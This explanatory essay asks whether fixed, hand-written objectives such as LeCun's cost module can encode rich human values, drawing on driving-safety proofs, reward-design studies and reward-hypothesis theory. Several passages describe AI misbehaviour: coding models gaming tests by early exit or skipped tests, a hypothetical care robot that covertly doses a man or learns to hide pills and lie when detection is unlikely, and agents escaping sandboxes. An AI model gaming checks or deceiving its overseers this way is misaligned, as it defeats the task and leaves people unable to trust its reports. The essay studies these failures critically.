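# Can a hand-written, fixed objective express rich human values?

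## What is a hand-written, fixed objective, and why would anyone want one?

An artificial agent's objective is the rule it uses to score states of the world, actions or plans, and so to choose what to do. In most current AI systems, training shapes whatever plays this role, along with everything else in the system. Some researchers propose instead that people write the objective themselves, as explicit code or formulas, and put it in a module that the system's learning cannot change. Such an objective is hand-written because it isn't fitted to data, and fixed because later experience doesn't alter it. The rest of the agent, including its knowledge of the world, continues to change as it learns.

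An objective can be hand-written or fixed without being both. Engineers can train a network on human ratings and then freeze it, which gives a fixed objective that nobody wrote by hand. A programmer can also write a formula and let learning adjust its numbers afterwards. The proposals discussed here combine both properties, mainly for stability. Critics mostly accept that such objectives are stable, but object that the ones people can write and check may cover only prohibitions and crude urges, leaving out most of what people care about.

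### A care robot and its parts

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly man in his flat. It brings his meals, watches for falls and hands him his heart medicine at eight each morning. One morning he says he does not want the medicine.

The robot's next action depends on a few components common to most designs for learning agents. A reward function scores what happens, for example by adding points for a dose taken and subtracting points for a collision. Some engineers instead use a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed, so higher numbers are worse. The world model is the learned part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the robot's own actions. It might predict that a cup will fall when it slides off the table, or that the man will get angry when someone asks him a third time.

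Many actions pay off only much later, so most agents also learn a value function, or critic, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring in future. The usual formula is an expected sum,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the present situation, r₁ is the reward one step from now, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With a good critic the robot need not simulate the next six months to register that a man who has stopped trusting it will refuse more doses in the spring.

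To plan, the robot proposes a sequence of actions, runs it through the world model, adds up the predicted costs, and revises the sequence until it can't find a lower total. Suppose the designers have written three cost terms: 10 for a missed dose, 50 for pressing on a person with more than a set force, and 0.1 for each minute of battery use. Leaving the pill by the bed takes a minute and costs 10.1. Sitting down with the man, asking why he refuses and phoning the nurse takes twenty minutes, and he still misses the dose, so that plan costs 12. Holding his jaw open gets the pill in but exceeds the force limit, so it costs a little over 50. Crushing the tablet into his porridge takes five minutes and costs 0.5.

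The search chooses the porridge plan because the cost function has no term for the man's refusal. No component has malfunctioned. The predictions were right, and the force term ruled out the assault, as its designers intended.

### LeCun's design

The best-known design with a fixed objective comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts later states, and the actor searches for good actions. A short-term memory records states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task. The cost module measures the agent's "discomfort" as a single number.

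That last module has two halves. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired: it takes in a state, perceived or imagined, and puts out one number for how bad the state is at that moment. The trainable critic predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later on. The actor looks for actions that minimise the two together, summed over the predicted future:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s).

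Each ICᵢ is one fixed term, such as a penalty for low battery, and uᵢ is its weight. TC, the critic, is also a weighted sum, but its terms are learned. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can calculate how a small change in an action would raise or lower the total, and use this to improve its plan step by step. The agent then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes again, and makes a new plan. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control.

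The critic learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost, which the fixed, hard-wired half computes. Memory stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost. In training, the critic takes a stored state s from time τ, predicts a cost, and compares it with the intrinsic cost recorded for a later time τ + δ. It then adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference.

LeCun gives examples of what should go into the intrinsic cost, but no code. Some concern the robot's body: overloads of external force, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, excessive power use, and low energy reserves. Others would help it learn, such as a reward for standing up and walking, for meeting new situations, or for having a visible effect on its surroundings. Handling dangerous tools would carry a high cost. Social drives would make the company and praise of humans rewarding to the robot, joy in nearby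 humans pleasant, and their pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published some months before the paper, adds the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" to the list.

LeCun covers the social items in a few sentence fragments. That alone proves little, since this is a position paper and he treats many of the other modules just as sketchily. But Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full time on how to give such agents safe motives, thinks the brevity hides the hardest part. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody yet knows what code to put in the module to make an agent care about people. He expects the bodily drives to work against human control, and a learned score for kindness to break down when the agent searches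 for ways to score highly.

### Why fix it?

LeCun says the module must be closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent behavioural collapse or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not explain how this would happen, but the mechanism is easy to infer. Training changes an agent so that its measured cost goes down. If training can also change the measure, it can lower the cost either by getting the man to take his medicine or by shrinking the penalty for a missed dose, and the second may well be easier. The critic learns from the same measure, so it would shift too. If the measure is fixed, experience keeps correcting the critic towards the same target.

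LeCun also gives an engineering argument for writing objectives rather than behaviour. Programs that specify a response for each condition fail when unexpected conditions arise, while an agent with an objective can search for another way to meet it. The designers also have less to write. LeCun lists two other methods, in which the agent learns from an expert by copying the expert's behaviour or by inferring an objective that the behaviour seems to serve. He places the inferred objective in the trainable critic rather than the immutable half.

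The immutability covers only part of what determines the agent's behaviour. The configurator sets the weights u₁ to uₖ, so it can reduce a fixed term's influence to zero without changing the term's formula. LeCun warns that complex modulation could make the drives, including safety guardrails, hard to control, so he suggests using only simple weights. The quantity that the actor minimises also includes the critic, which is learned, and the intrinsic cost takes its input from perception and the world model, which are learned too.

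LeCun also allows the agent to turn frequent plans into habits by training a policy that maps states directly to actions. When the agent acts from this policy, it uses neither the world model nor the cost, so the fixed objective governs its behaviour only through what the policy learned from earlier planning.

### From drives to guardrails

LeCun's later lectures present the design as "objective-driven AI". *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the version he gave at Harvard, splits the objective into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and immutable guardrail objectives, which "ensure safety". The guardrails apply to every step of a predicted course of action, not just its end. When the agent plans at several levels, as in his example of a journey from an office at New York University to Paris, each level has its own guardrails. LeCun wants systems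 that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

This is a clearer arrangement for the care robot. A nurse may change the task "get the dose into him by nine" tomorrow, but the guardrail "never press harder than this" applies to every task. LeCun's guardrails also go beyond force limits. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for an earlier talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) applies the scheme to a chatbot, with guardrail terms to control factuality, toxicity and style, none of which a sensor can measure. The same slides list "Learning Cost Modules" among the problems still to solve.

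In August 2025 LeCun restated the idea on LinkedIn. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes him as wanting to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can act only towards objectives that people give them, subject to guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his examples, which range from subservience to humans and empathy to not running people over and not swinging an arm about when people are near, particularly while holding a kitchen knife. Some of these would be much harder to write than others, but he presents them as the same kind of thing.

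LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such systems. The company says it aims to build agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan tasks "subject to safety guardrails". Its intended uses include robotics and healthcare, so a care robot fits its plans. Its public statement leaves open whether people will write those guardrails by hand and whether learning will be able to alter them.

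Yann LeCun's remarks in autumn 2026 do not settle the question either. In Seoul on 12 October, he spoke mostly about world models and industry (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). According to a Chinese-language account of the same visit, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he added that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act, whereas language models depend on rules instilled in training. He conceded that this is not simple but called it a solvable engineering problem.

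Two weeks earlier, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) had asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That may be right, but it offers little reassurance about his own design, because the robot with the porridge was also doing exactly what its objective scored best.

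### What the robot can measure

Most of the disagreement is about which of the robot's duties a fixed formula could score. Some duties require only a sensor reading, but others depend on concepts that no sensor measures directly, such as consent, fairness, dignity or friendship. In the chapters that follow, "rich values" means values that depend on concepts of this kind.

| Duty | What the robot can read | What remains to judge |
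|---|---|---|
| Keep enough charge | Battery level | Nothing |
| Do not press hard on him | Force in the arm | Very little, once someone has chosen the limit |
| Move slowly near people | Speed, distance to objects | Which of the objects is a person |
| Give the dose on time | Clock, pill count in the dispenser | Whether he swallowed it |
| Notice that he is in pain | Face, voice, posture | Whether the grimace is pain, effort or a joke |
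| Respect his refusal | His words and gestures | Whether he understood, whether he meant it, how far it extends |
| Protect his dignity | Hardly anything directly | Nearly all of it |

The boundary is not sharp, because a rule that seems to need only sensors may also need a learned detector, which is a trained model that detects whether a concept applies to what the agent perceives or imagines. To move slowly near people, the robot needs a trained vision system that can tell the man from his coat stand. The kitchen-knife rule likewise combines arm speed, which the robot can measure, with "people" and "knife", which a detector has to recognise. In LeCun's list of drives, a few lines of code can score low energy reserves, but joy in nearby humans needs a detector before any formula can reward it.

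Refusal is an example of why a proxy may not help. A designer can write a term that penalises the robot for offering the medicine again after the man has said "no". Anyone can read and test that term. But he may say "no, with juice" and want the pill. He may say yes the ninth time because he is tired of being asked, or turn the pill down because he thinks it is his late wife's. The term depends on whether he says "no", which is an unreliable sign of refusal in just the cases where respecting him takes some care.

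### Three questions and a dilemma

People arguing about fixed objectives often confuse three questions. The first is whether an objective can represent a value, meaning that some function that assigns numbers to states or histories of the world ranks them as the value does. The second is whether people can write that function down. The third is whether anyone can verify, before the robot enters the flat, that what the designers wrote matches what they meant, including in situations they never thought of.

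The answers can differ. A function that sorts pained faces from tired ones presumably exists, since nurses do this every day, but nobody has managed to write it as explicit rules. A committee could write four thousand clauses about refusals, but no one could then tell how they would interact. The battery term is easy to write and verify, but it doesn't represent anything people would call a human value.

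LeCun briefly answers the second and third questions. In the MIT slides he compares designing objectives to making laws, which people have long done for each other and for organisations more capable than any individual, and he proposes to check the results by trial and error in sandboxed systems. The comparison with law is less helpful than it looks, because legislators can write "reasonable care" and rely on judges and citizens who already have some idea of what is reasonable. A cost module containing those words would need a separate, learned part to apply them.

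That is the dilemma in miniature. Set out in full, it runs:

1. What people can write by hand and verify consists of guardrails and crude drives: terms that score conditions which sensors, or short computations on sensor readings, can detect.
2. Rich values depend on concepts that no sensor measures directly, and no combination of guardrails and crude drives adds up to them.
3. An agent that acts on rich values therefore needs learned parts that supply those concepts.
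4. Learned parts can drift, when further learning changes what the system in effect pursues. They can also misgeneralise, which means agreeing with the intended goal in training and departing from it in new situations.
5. Those are the failures that designers hoped to prevent by fixing the objective.
6. So designers can have a fixed objective without rich values, or rich values without the protection of a fixed objective.

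Each step can be challenged. The second premise may be wrong, because many simple drives, in layers, might add up to something rich. The third is false if a short objective can point to human values, or leave the decisions to people, without containing the concepts itself. The fourth is weak because it establishes only that something can go wrong, not how often. Freezing a detector after training stops it from drifting but doesn't prevent misgeneralisation, and a critic that keeps learning from fixed inborn signals might go wrong rarely enough to be acceptable.

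The conclusion is also more absolute than the premises justify. A designer could put the force limit in a fixed module, leave respect for refusals to a learned one, and accept a different level of assurance for each. Whether this avoids the dilemma or only recreates it inside one robot depends on how much of what matters is left to the learned module, and on what the robot does when the two modules disagree.

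## Which objectives can be written in code and checked?

A force limit needs one sensor and one number. Engineers have written and proved much more ambitious rules, mostly for cars. The rule about following distance is a good example of what such a proof covers.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replaced the law's "reasonable care" with a set of formulas for drivers called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars driving the same way in one lane, it demands a gap of at least

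d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front one. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate by at most a while it does so, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop.

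If two cars are travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and values of 2, 5 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B, the rear car covers 12.75 metres before it brakes and 67.6 metres while braking. The front car stops within 39.1 metres, so the gap must be about 41 metres.

The proof that this works is a short induction. Two cars can't touch without first being too close. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, and then it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows for the worst that can happen in that time, so the cars don't crash. Afterwards, either the gap is safe or the rear car is stopped and may not start until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies to the next stretch of road, and so on for the whole journey.

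The result depends on the front car never reversing and never braking harder than B, though the rear car cannot know what the front car's brakes can do. If the designers set B to infinity, they need no assumption about those brakes, but the gap in the example grows to 80 metres and traffic stops flowing normally. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors therefore want regulators to choose the numbers. They similarly let the driver assume that a child who might be standing behind a parked car won't suddenly step out.

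People used the concept of reasonable care to decide which risks a driver may ignore, then wrote their answers into the formula as constants. The formula itself doesn't contain the concept. This method lets hand-written rules do more than the dilemma's first premise suggests. It works because driving in a lane involves few variables and a society can settle on one value of B for millions of cars.

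### What the proof leaves out

Software can check such proofs line by line. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, put the rule into KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their theorem has the form

start conditions → [(control; motion)*] no collision,

which means that from any permitted start, after any number of rounds of control and motion, the cars have not collided. It covers every controller that stays within the rule's limits, so the part that chooses the speed could be a neural network.

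The theorem is about the variables of a model. Strauss and Mitsch note that the proof leaves open whether the model describes real driving and whether the car's software matches the model. They handle the second question with a monitor that compares measured values with the model while the car drives.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) show in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* how easily a model and its software can differ. They proved that a car following a published specification would never collide with the car ahead or behind in its lane. In the specification, "brake" meant slowing down. In the default set-up of the simulator that came with it, "brake" meant lowering a target speed by one step, so a car doing 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to the simulator. When they trained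 a new network with real brakes, their verifier found that it was unsafe too, with 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default environment. The written rule was useful because it exposed these faults, and it can also serve as a shield that blocks the network's unsafe actions.

Even a faithful model takes its inputs from perception, which can be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of error: the system can miss an object, see one that isn't there, misjudge its position or speed, or misread its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A sideways error of five metres is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the system places the vehicle in the lane, where the car must start braking firmly at once, or on the verge, where it needn't.

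*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that after a missed detection, the planner mistakes an unsafe state for a safe one. The formula omits the gap to any car the system hasn't noticed. Verification can include perception only by making assumptions about it. *ScenicProver* (2025) proves that an emergency-braking system keeps its distance, assuming that the radar and laser sensors meet their manufacturers' guarantees. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) assigns a probability to each correct detection and derives bounds on safe travel that hold with high probability.

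The planner and the sensors therefore come with different kinds of assurance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the planner correct, but test perception statistically on recorded data, with at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They chose this split because they wanted fewer than one death per billion hours of driving, and showing that by road tests alone would take some 30 billion miles, repeated after every change to the planning software.

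*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) concludes that, under its model's assumptions, only sensing failures could lead to a safety incident, and that many of those failures are harmless, such as missing an object 50 metres off the road. This is progress for cars, because engineers can measure and improve how well a car senses car-sized objects. They can do the same for the force sensing that the care robot's force limit depends on. A rule about respecting refusals would also leave only a sensing problem, but recognising a refusal is nearly the whole difficulty.

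### Braking without reason

Some traffic rules translate into logic less smoothly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, let a language model suggest driving actions and check each one against German traffic law. They write the law in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at all times") to ordinary logic. The distance rule becomes

G(precedes(other, self) → keeps_safe_distance(self, other)).

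Every term in the formula is computed from positions and speeds. The checker computes all the states the car could reach while obeying the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other vehicles. If no such state remains at some point within the planning horizon, the checker rejects the action.

Their second rule says that a driver may not brake abruptly without reason. The formula has the same shape, G(brakes_abruptly → braking_justification), but it needs a definition of justification. Lin and colleagues count braking as justified when the car is carrying out its fail-safe manoeuvre, which it does when it finds no verified action. This definition is exact and checkable, but it is narrower than the law. A human driver might brake hard because a ball has rolled into the road and a child may follow. That is a good reason to brake, but under the formula it justifies braking only if the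 planner can find no verified action.

The rules can also conflict. In one test, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres a second, slightly too fast. If the car ahead had braked suddenly, the test car could have kept its distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbade. It could not satisfy both rules, so it made its fail-safe stop. Ranking the rules can settle such conflicts, as long as someone foresees them. The guarantee also depends on how well the system predicts other traffic, as Lin and colleagues stress.

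### Rewards for code and mathematics

Code can score programs and mathematical proofs directly, without a camera, because they are already inside the computer. To train a model to program, developers write tests and give a reward of 1 if the program passes them all. For mathematics, they can use a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Both rewards are hand-written and fixed, and neither needs a learned judge.

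Models still find ways around objectives that can be checked in code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes two tricks a model learned while training on coding tasks. One was to exit the program with a success code before all the tests had run, and the other was to raise an exception that made the test framework skip the tests. Both are examples of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose.

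A good proof checker is much harder to cheat because it relies on only a small core of logic. But someone has to translate the statement to be proved from ordinary mathematics, and the translation can go wrong. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation can produce a theorem that is easy to prove for reasons unrelated to the original, and a valid proof of it earns the full reward. The checker verifies only that the proof fits the statement, so a person usually has to read the statement to judge whether it matches the intended one.

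### How well do experts write rewards?

Most tasks have neither a theorem nor a test suite, so designers have to combine several terms into a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examines how well researchers had done this for cars. Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. They also devised eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a flaw, while the last three are warnings.

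| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for behaviour that merely tends to go with good driving? | Yes in 13 of 19 publications, e.g. for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Do learned agents exploit loopholes? | No blatant cases; one team reported cars clinging to the track centre |
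| Does it leave out something that matters? | Yes in all 10, by the reviewers' own judgement |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, all 8 teams that described their process |
| Is the published description complete? | Only 1 of 10 |

The check on risk finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for a completed trip, −5 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. The expected rewards are equal when the chance p of completing the trip satisfies 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0, so p is one third. That amounts to two crashes for every completed trip, or one crash per trip-length driven, because each crash happens halfway. At any lower crash rate, driving has the higher expected reward.

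Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for nine published rewards and compared the results with American accident figures. Even under the strictest reward, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would have counted as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, and the researchers say it shouldn't be held to real-world standards.

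The low crash penalties in the others are excusable because they were there to help the agent learn. If the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly may find that it scores better by not setting off, and so never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. But the published rewards did not separate such aids from the real objective.

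In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, the same group (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to write a reward function for a toy world. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to keep the agent fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

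A simple reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Yet 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best strategy failed the task in at least some layouts. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was the best state and scored it 1. Hungry but not thirsty scored 0.3, fed but thirsty −0.35, and both hungry and thirsty −1. With these scores, the agent's best strategy is to drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. It gets 0.3 a step for staying at the water, but on the way to the food it may become thirsty and lose a point a step. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was in this way, and only 30% mentioned that the agent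 would add up the scores over time.

Trial and error also led participants to pass over better rewards. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 68% had rejected another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. When they lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07). This is a problem for LeCun's design, in which the cost module stays fixed while everything else keeps changing. If designers tune the module by watching one version of an agent learn, they have little reason to expect it to suit later versions.

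### Repairs that bring people back in

More recent work tries to replace trial and error with a method. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and add a learned correction:

new reward = hand-written reward + g.

An agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its behaviour with that of a reference agent and says which is better, and a neural network g learns from the answers. The training rule keeps g close to zero wherever the hand-written reward ranked the two behaviours as the person did. Where the rankings differed, the rule tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise the score of the better one, because most bad rewards score something too highly. For example, a traffic controller rewarded for average speed could get a high score by having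 vehicles block the on-ramps.

The method matched or beat competing methods on a set of tasks prone to such gaming, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the experiments, though, a formula for the true reward generated the answers in place of a person, so they reflected consistent goals with a known kind of noise. The finished reward also contains a neural network, which nobody can check by reading.

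Language models can also write reward code in seconds. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway driving. Asking a model directly for a reward function often produced poor results, and even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often worked no better than no description at all. In their own method, EARS, two language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator, who discuss the task and write a short list of measurable features as code, such as the share of the population in critical condition. The system then invents pairs of outcomes, collects judgements of which is better, and fits a weight to each feature. The resulting rewards were much closer to the true ones.

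Here the preference data determine only the weights, so the result is a short sum that people can read. The judgements came from a formula or from another language model, which had learned from human writing. The choice of objectives is also limited from the start, because the discussion includes only objectives that the available observations can measure.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) breaks reward design into steps that a non-expert could follow. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". Each fundamental objective then gets one or more measurable variables, and an algorithm picks the set that is easiest to measure while still accounting for the others through cause and effect. Finally, a person chooses between pairs of outcomes, and each choice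 narrows the range of possible weights. The number of choices needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

The last step has firm mathematics behind it, but the difficult part is the earlier step of turning objectives into variables. Shi and Knox represent "minimise collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk. A heavy car that hits a pedestrian may slow down less sharply than one that makes an emergency stop, so the collision could score better on this measure. For passenger discomfort they use a single number, "passenger satisfaction", without saying how to measure it. If proxies can be gamed, they advise using several different ones, so that gaming them all requires something close to the behaviour people want. If no measurable variable captures an objective, they suggest reconsidering the objective. That is sensible engineering, but for the old man's dignity it would mean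 dropping the objective or replacing it with something a sensor can measure.

None of the three methods uses an objective written entirely by hand. A dozen fitted weights are a small departure, since people can inspect them, freeze them and test them one at a time. A learned correction is a larger departure, because it can contain anything the network learned from the comparisons.

### Lying and getting caught

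Some objectives are easy to state but hard to write in code and check. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for getting caught lying. In practice the two are the same, because the penalty comes only when something detects the lie, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one.

Suppose the care robot earns 5 points for reporting that the man has taken his pill, and loses 50 if the nurse finds that the report was false. If she catches one false report in five, the robot loses an average of 10 points per lie, more than the 5 it earns. If it learns to drop the pill behind the bed and she catches only one in twenty, the average loss falls to 2.5 points, and lying raises its score. Training can thus reduce the penalty by making the robot more honest or better at hiding the pill, and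 the formula has no term that distinguishes the two. A tenfold penalty would help, but only until the chance of discovery falls below one in a hundred.

A limit on how hard a robot presses is easy to check, because a sensor will nearly always detect when the robot exceeds it, as long as the sensor works and the robot doesn't tamper with it. A rule against lying is harder to check, because a lie is a mismatch between what the robot says and what it believes, and someone observing its behaviour can see only what it says.

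Designers can reduce the gap by training on cases where they know the truth and catch every lie. The penalty then matches their intention in training, but the agent could learn either to be honest or to be honest whenever someone might check, and designers can't tell which from the rewards alone. To penalise the lie itself, the objective would have to read the agent's beliefs from its internal state. In a system that learned its own concepts, that probably requires a learned detector, so the fixed rule would again depend on a trained part.

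### Poor practice or a deeper limit?

The studies don't show that nobody will ever write down kindness, even though experts failed to write four correct numbers for a toy grid. The grid had a correct answer one line long, and participants missed it because they judged states one by one and forgot that the agent would add up the rewards. A minute's arithmetic would have exposed the fault in the driving rewards that scored a crash higher than a parked car. Those are errors of practice, and people can learn to avoid them. The engineers behind the distance rule did far better on a harder problem by stating their assumptions and proving what followed.

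The EARS result also fits this reading. The language models had a detailed description of the reward they were supposed to write, and still often got it wrong. The reward could be written in code, so the errors came from translating the description into code, and better models or better checks may well fix them.

But the narrow tasks came with a true score, which rich values lack. Booth and colleagues needed that score to determine that 53% of the rewards were wrong, and they acknowledge that specifying one is itself the hard part in many settings. Their experiment therefore measures how often people fail when the goal is already clear, and it provides little evidence about whether dignity can be written down at all. It does show that a designer's sense that each term looks reasonable is a very poor check, and for a rich value the designer may have little else to go on.

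An objective can be partly checked even without a definition of the value it is meant to express. People can see without a theory of dignity that phoning the nurse is better than hiding a crushed tablet in the man's porridge, but the cost function from the previous chapter ranks hiding the tablet as better. Comparing an objective's rankings with people's judgments is the second of Knox's checks, and it works for any value on which people agree about particular cases. It can show that an objective is wrong, but no list of passed comparisons shows that it is right. How long the list would have to be depends on how much information the value contains. The distance between two cars doesn't need such a list, because the proof covers every case the model allows.

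## Could a reward function represent rich values even in principle?

Comparing an objective's rankings with people's judgements makes sense only if some function could match those judgements. Even if someone could write down any function, regardless of length or effort, it would still be an open question whether a reward that the agent adds up over time can express values such as keeping promises or treating people fairly.

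Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards have meaning only through the preferences they stand for. To represent a value, a reward function must give expected total rewards that rank the agent's possible ways of behaving in the same order as the value does.

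### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

They start from preferences between histories, which are full sequences of what an agent observes and does. Because a plan can turn out in several ways, they also compare lotteries over histories. In the table, A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory.

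| Condition | Definition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Any two prospects are comparable |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences don't run in circles |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing both with the same third prospect doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Every risk has a break-even point |

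If preferences meet all four, some utility function u exists whose expected value ranks every lottery correctly. To turn it into a reward, pay the agent the change in utility whenever a step t follows a history h:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h).

Adding up these rewards cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the whole history. So every value that meets the four conditions has a reward function, as long as the reward can depend on everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

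Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, usually the current state and action. For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Utility then has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A step can add a fixed amount and make everything after it matter less, but it can't turn the better of two continuations into the worse one. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five conditions are both necessary and sufficient, and they have published a version of the proof in Lean.

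### The same side every time

Suppose the care robot puts out the old man's glasses twice a day, first in the bedroom and then in the kitchen. He finds them by touch, so he wants them on the same side in both rooms, but he doesn't mind which side. "Always left" and "always right" are therefore acceptable policies, and the two mixed policies are not.

Call the rewards for left and right a_L and a_R in the bedroom, and b_L and b_R in the kitchen. Because the robot alternates between the rooms, the four policies are worth

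V(left, left) = k(a_L + γb_L)
V(right, right) = k(a_R + γb_R)
V(left, right) = k(a_L + γb_R)
V(right, left) = k(a_R + γb_L),

with k = 1/(1 − γ²). If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are each optimal in the bedroom, and each optimal in the kitchen. A robot that goes left in one room and right in the other is then also choosing optimally everywhere. It doesn't help to let one acceptable policy score higher than the other. The acceptable pair and the mixed pair have the same combined value, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the mixed ones.

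Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used an equivalent example to prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks. Another example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets for each setting, and tested whether a Markov reward could single them out. In nearly every setting it failed for some sets, and it failed more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. Random sets are a poor model of human values, so the exact failure rate matters little, but wanting consistency, as in the grid example, is not unusual.

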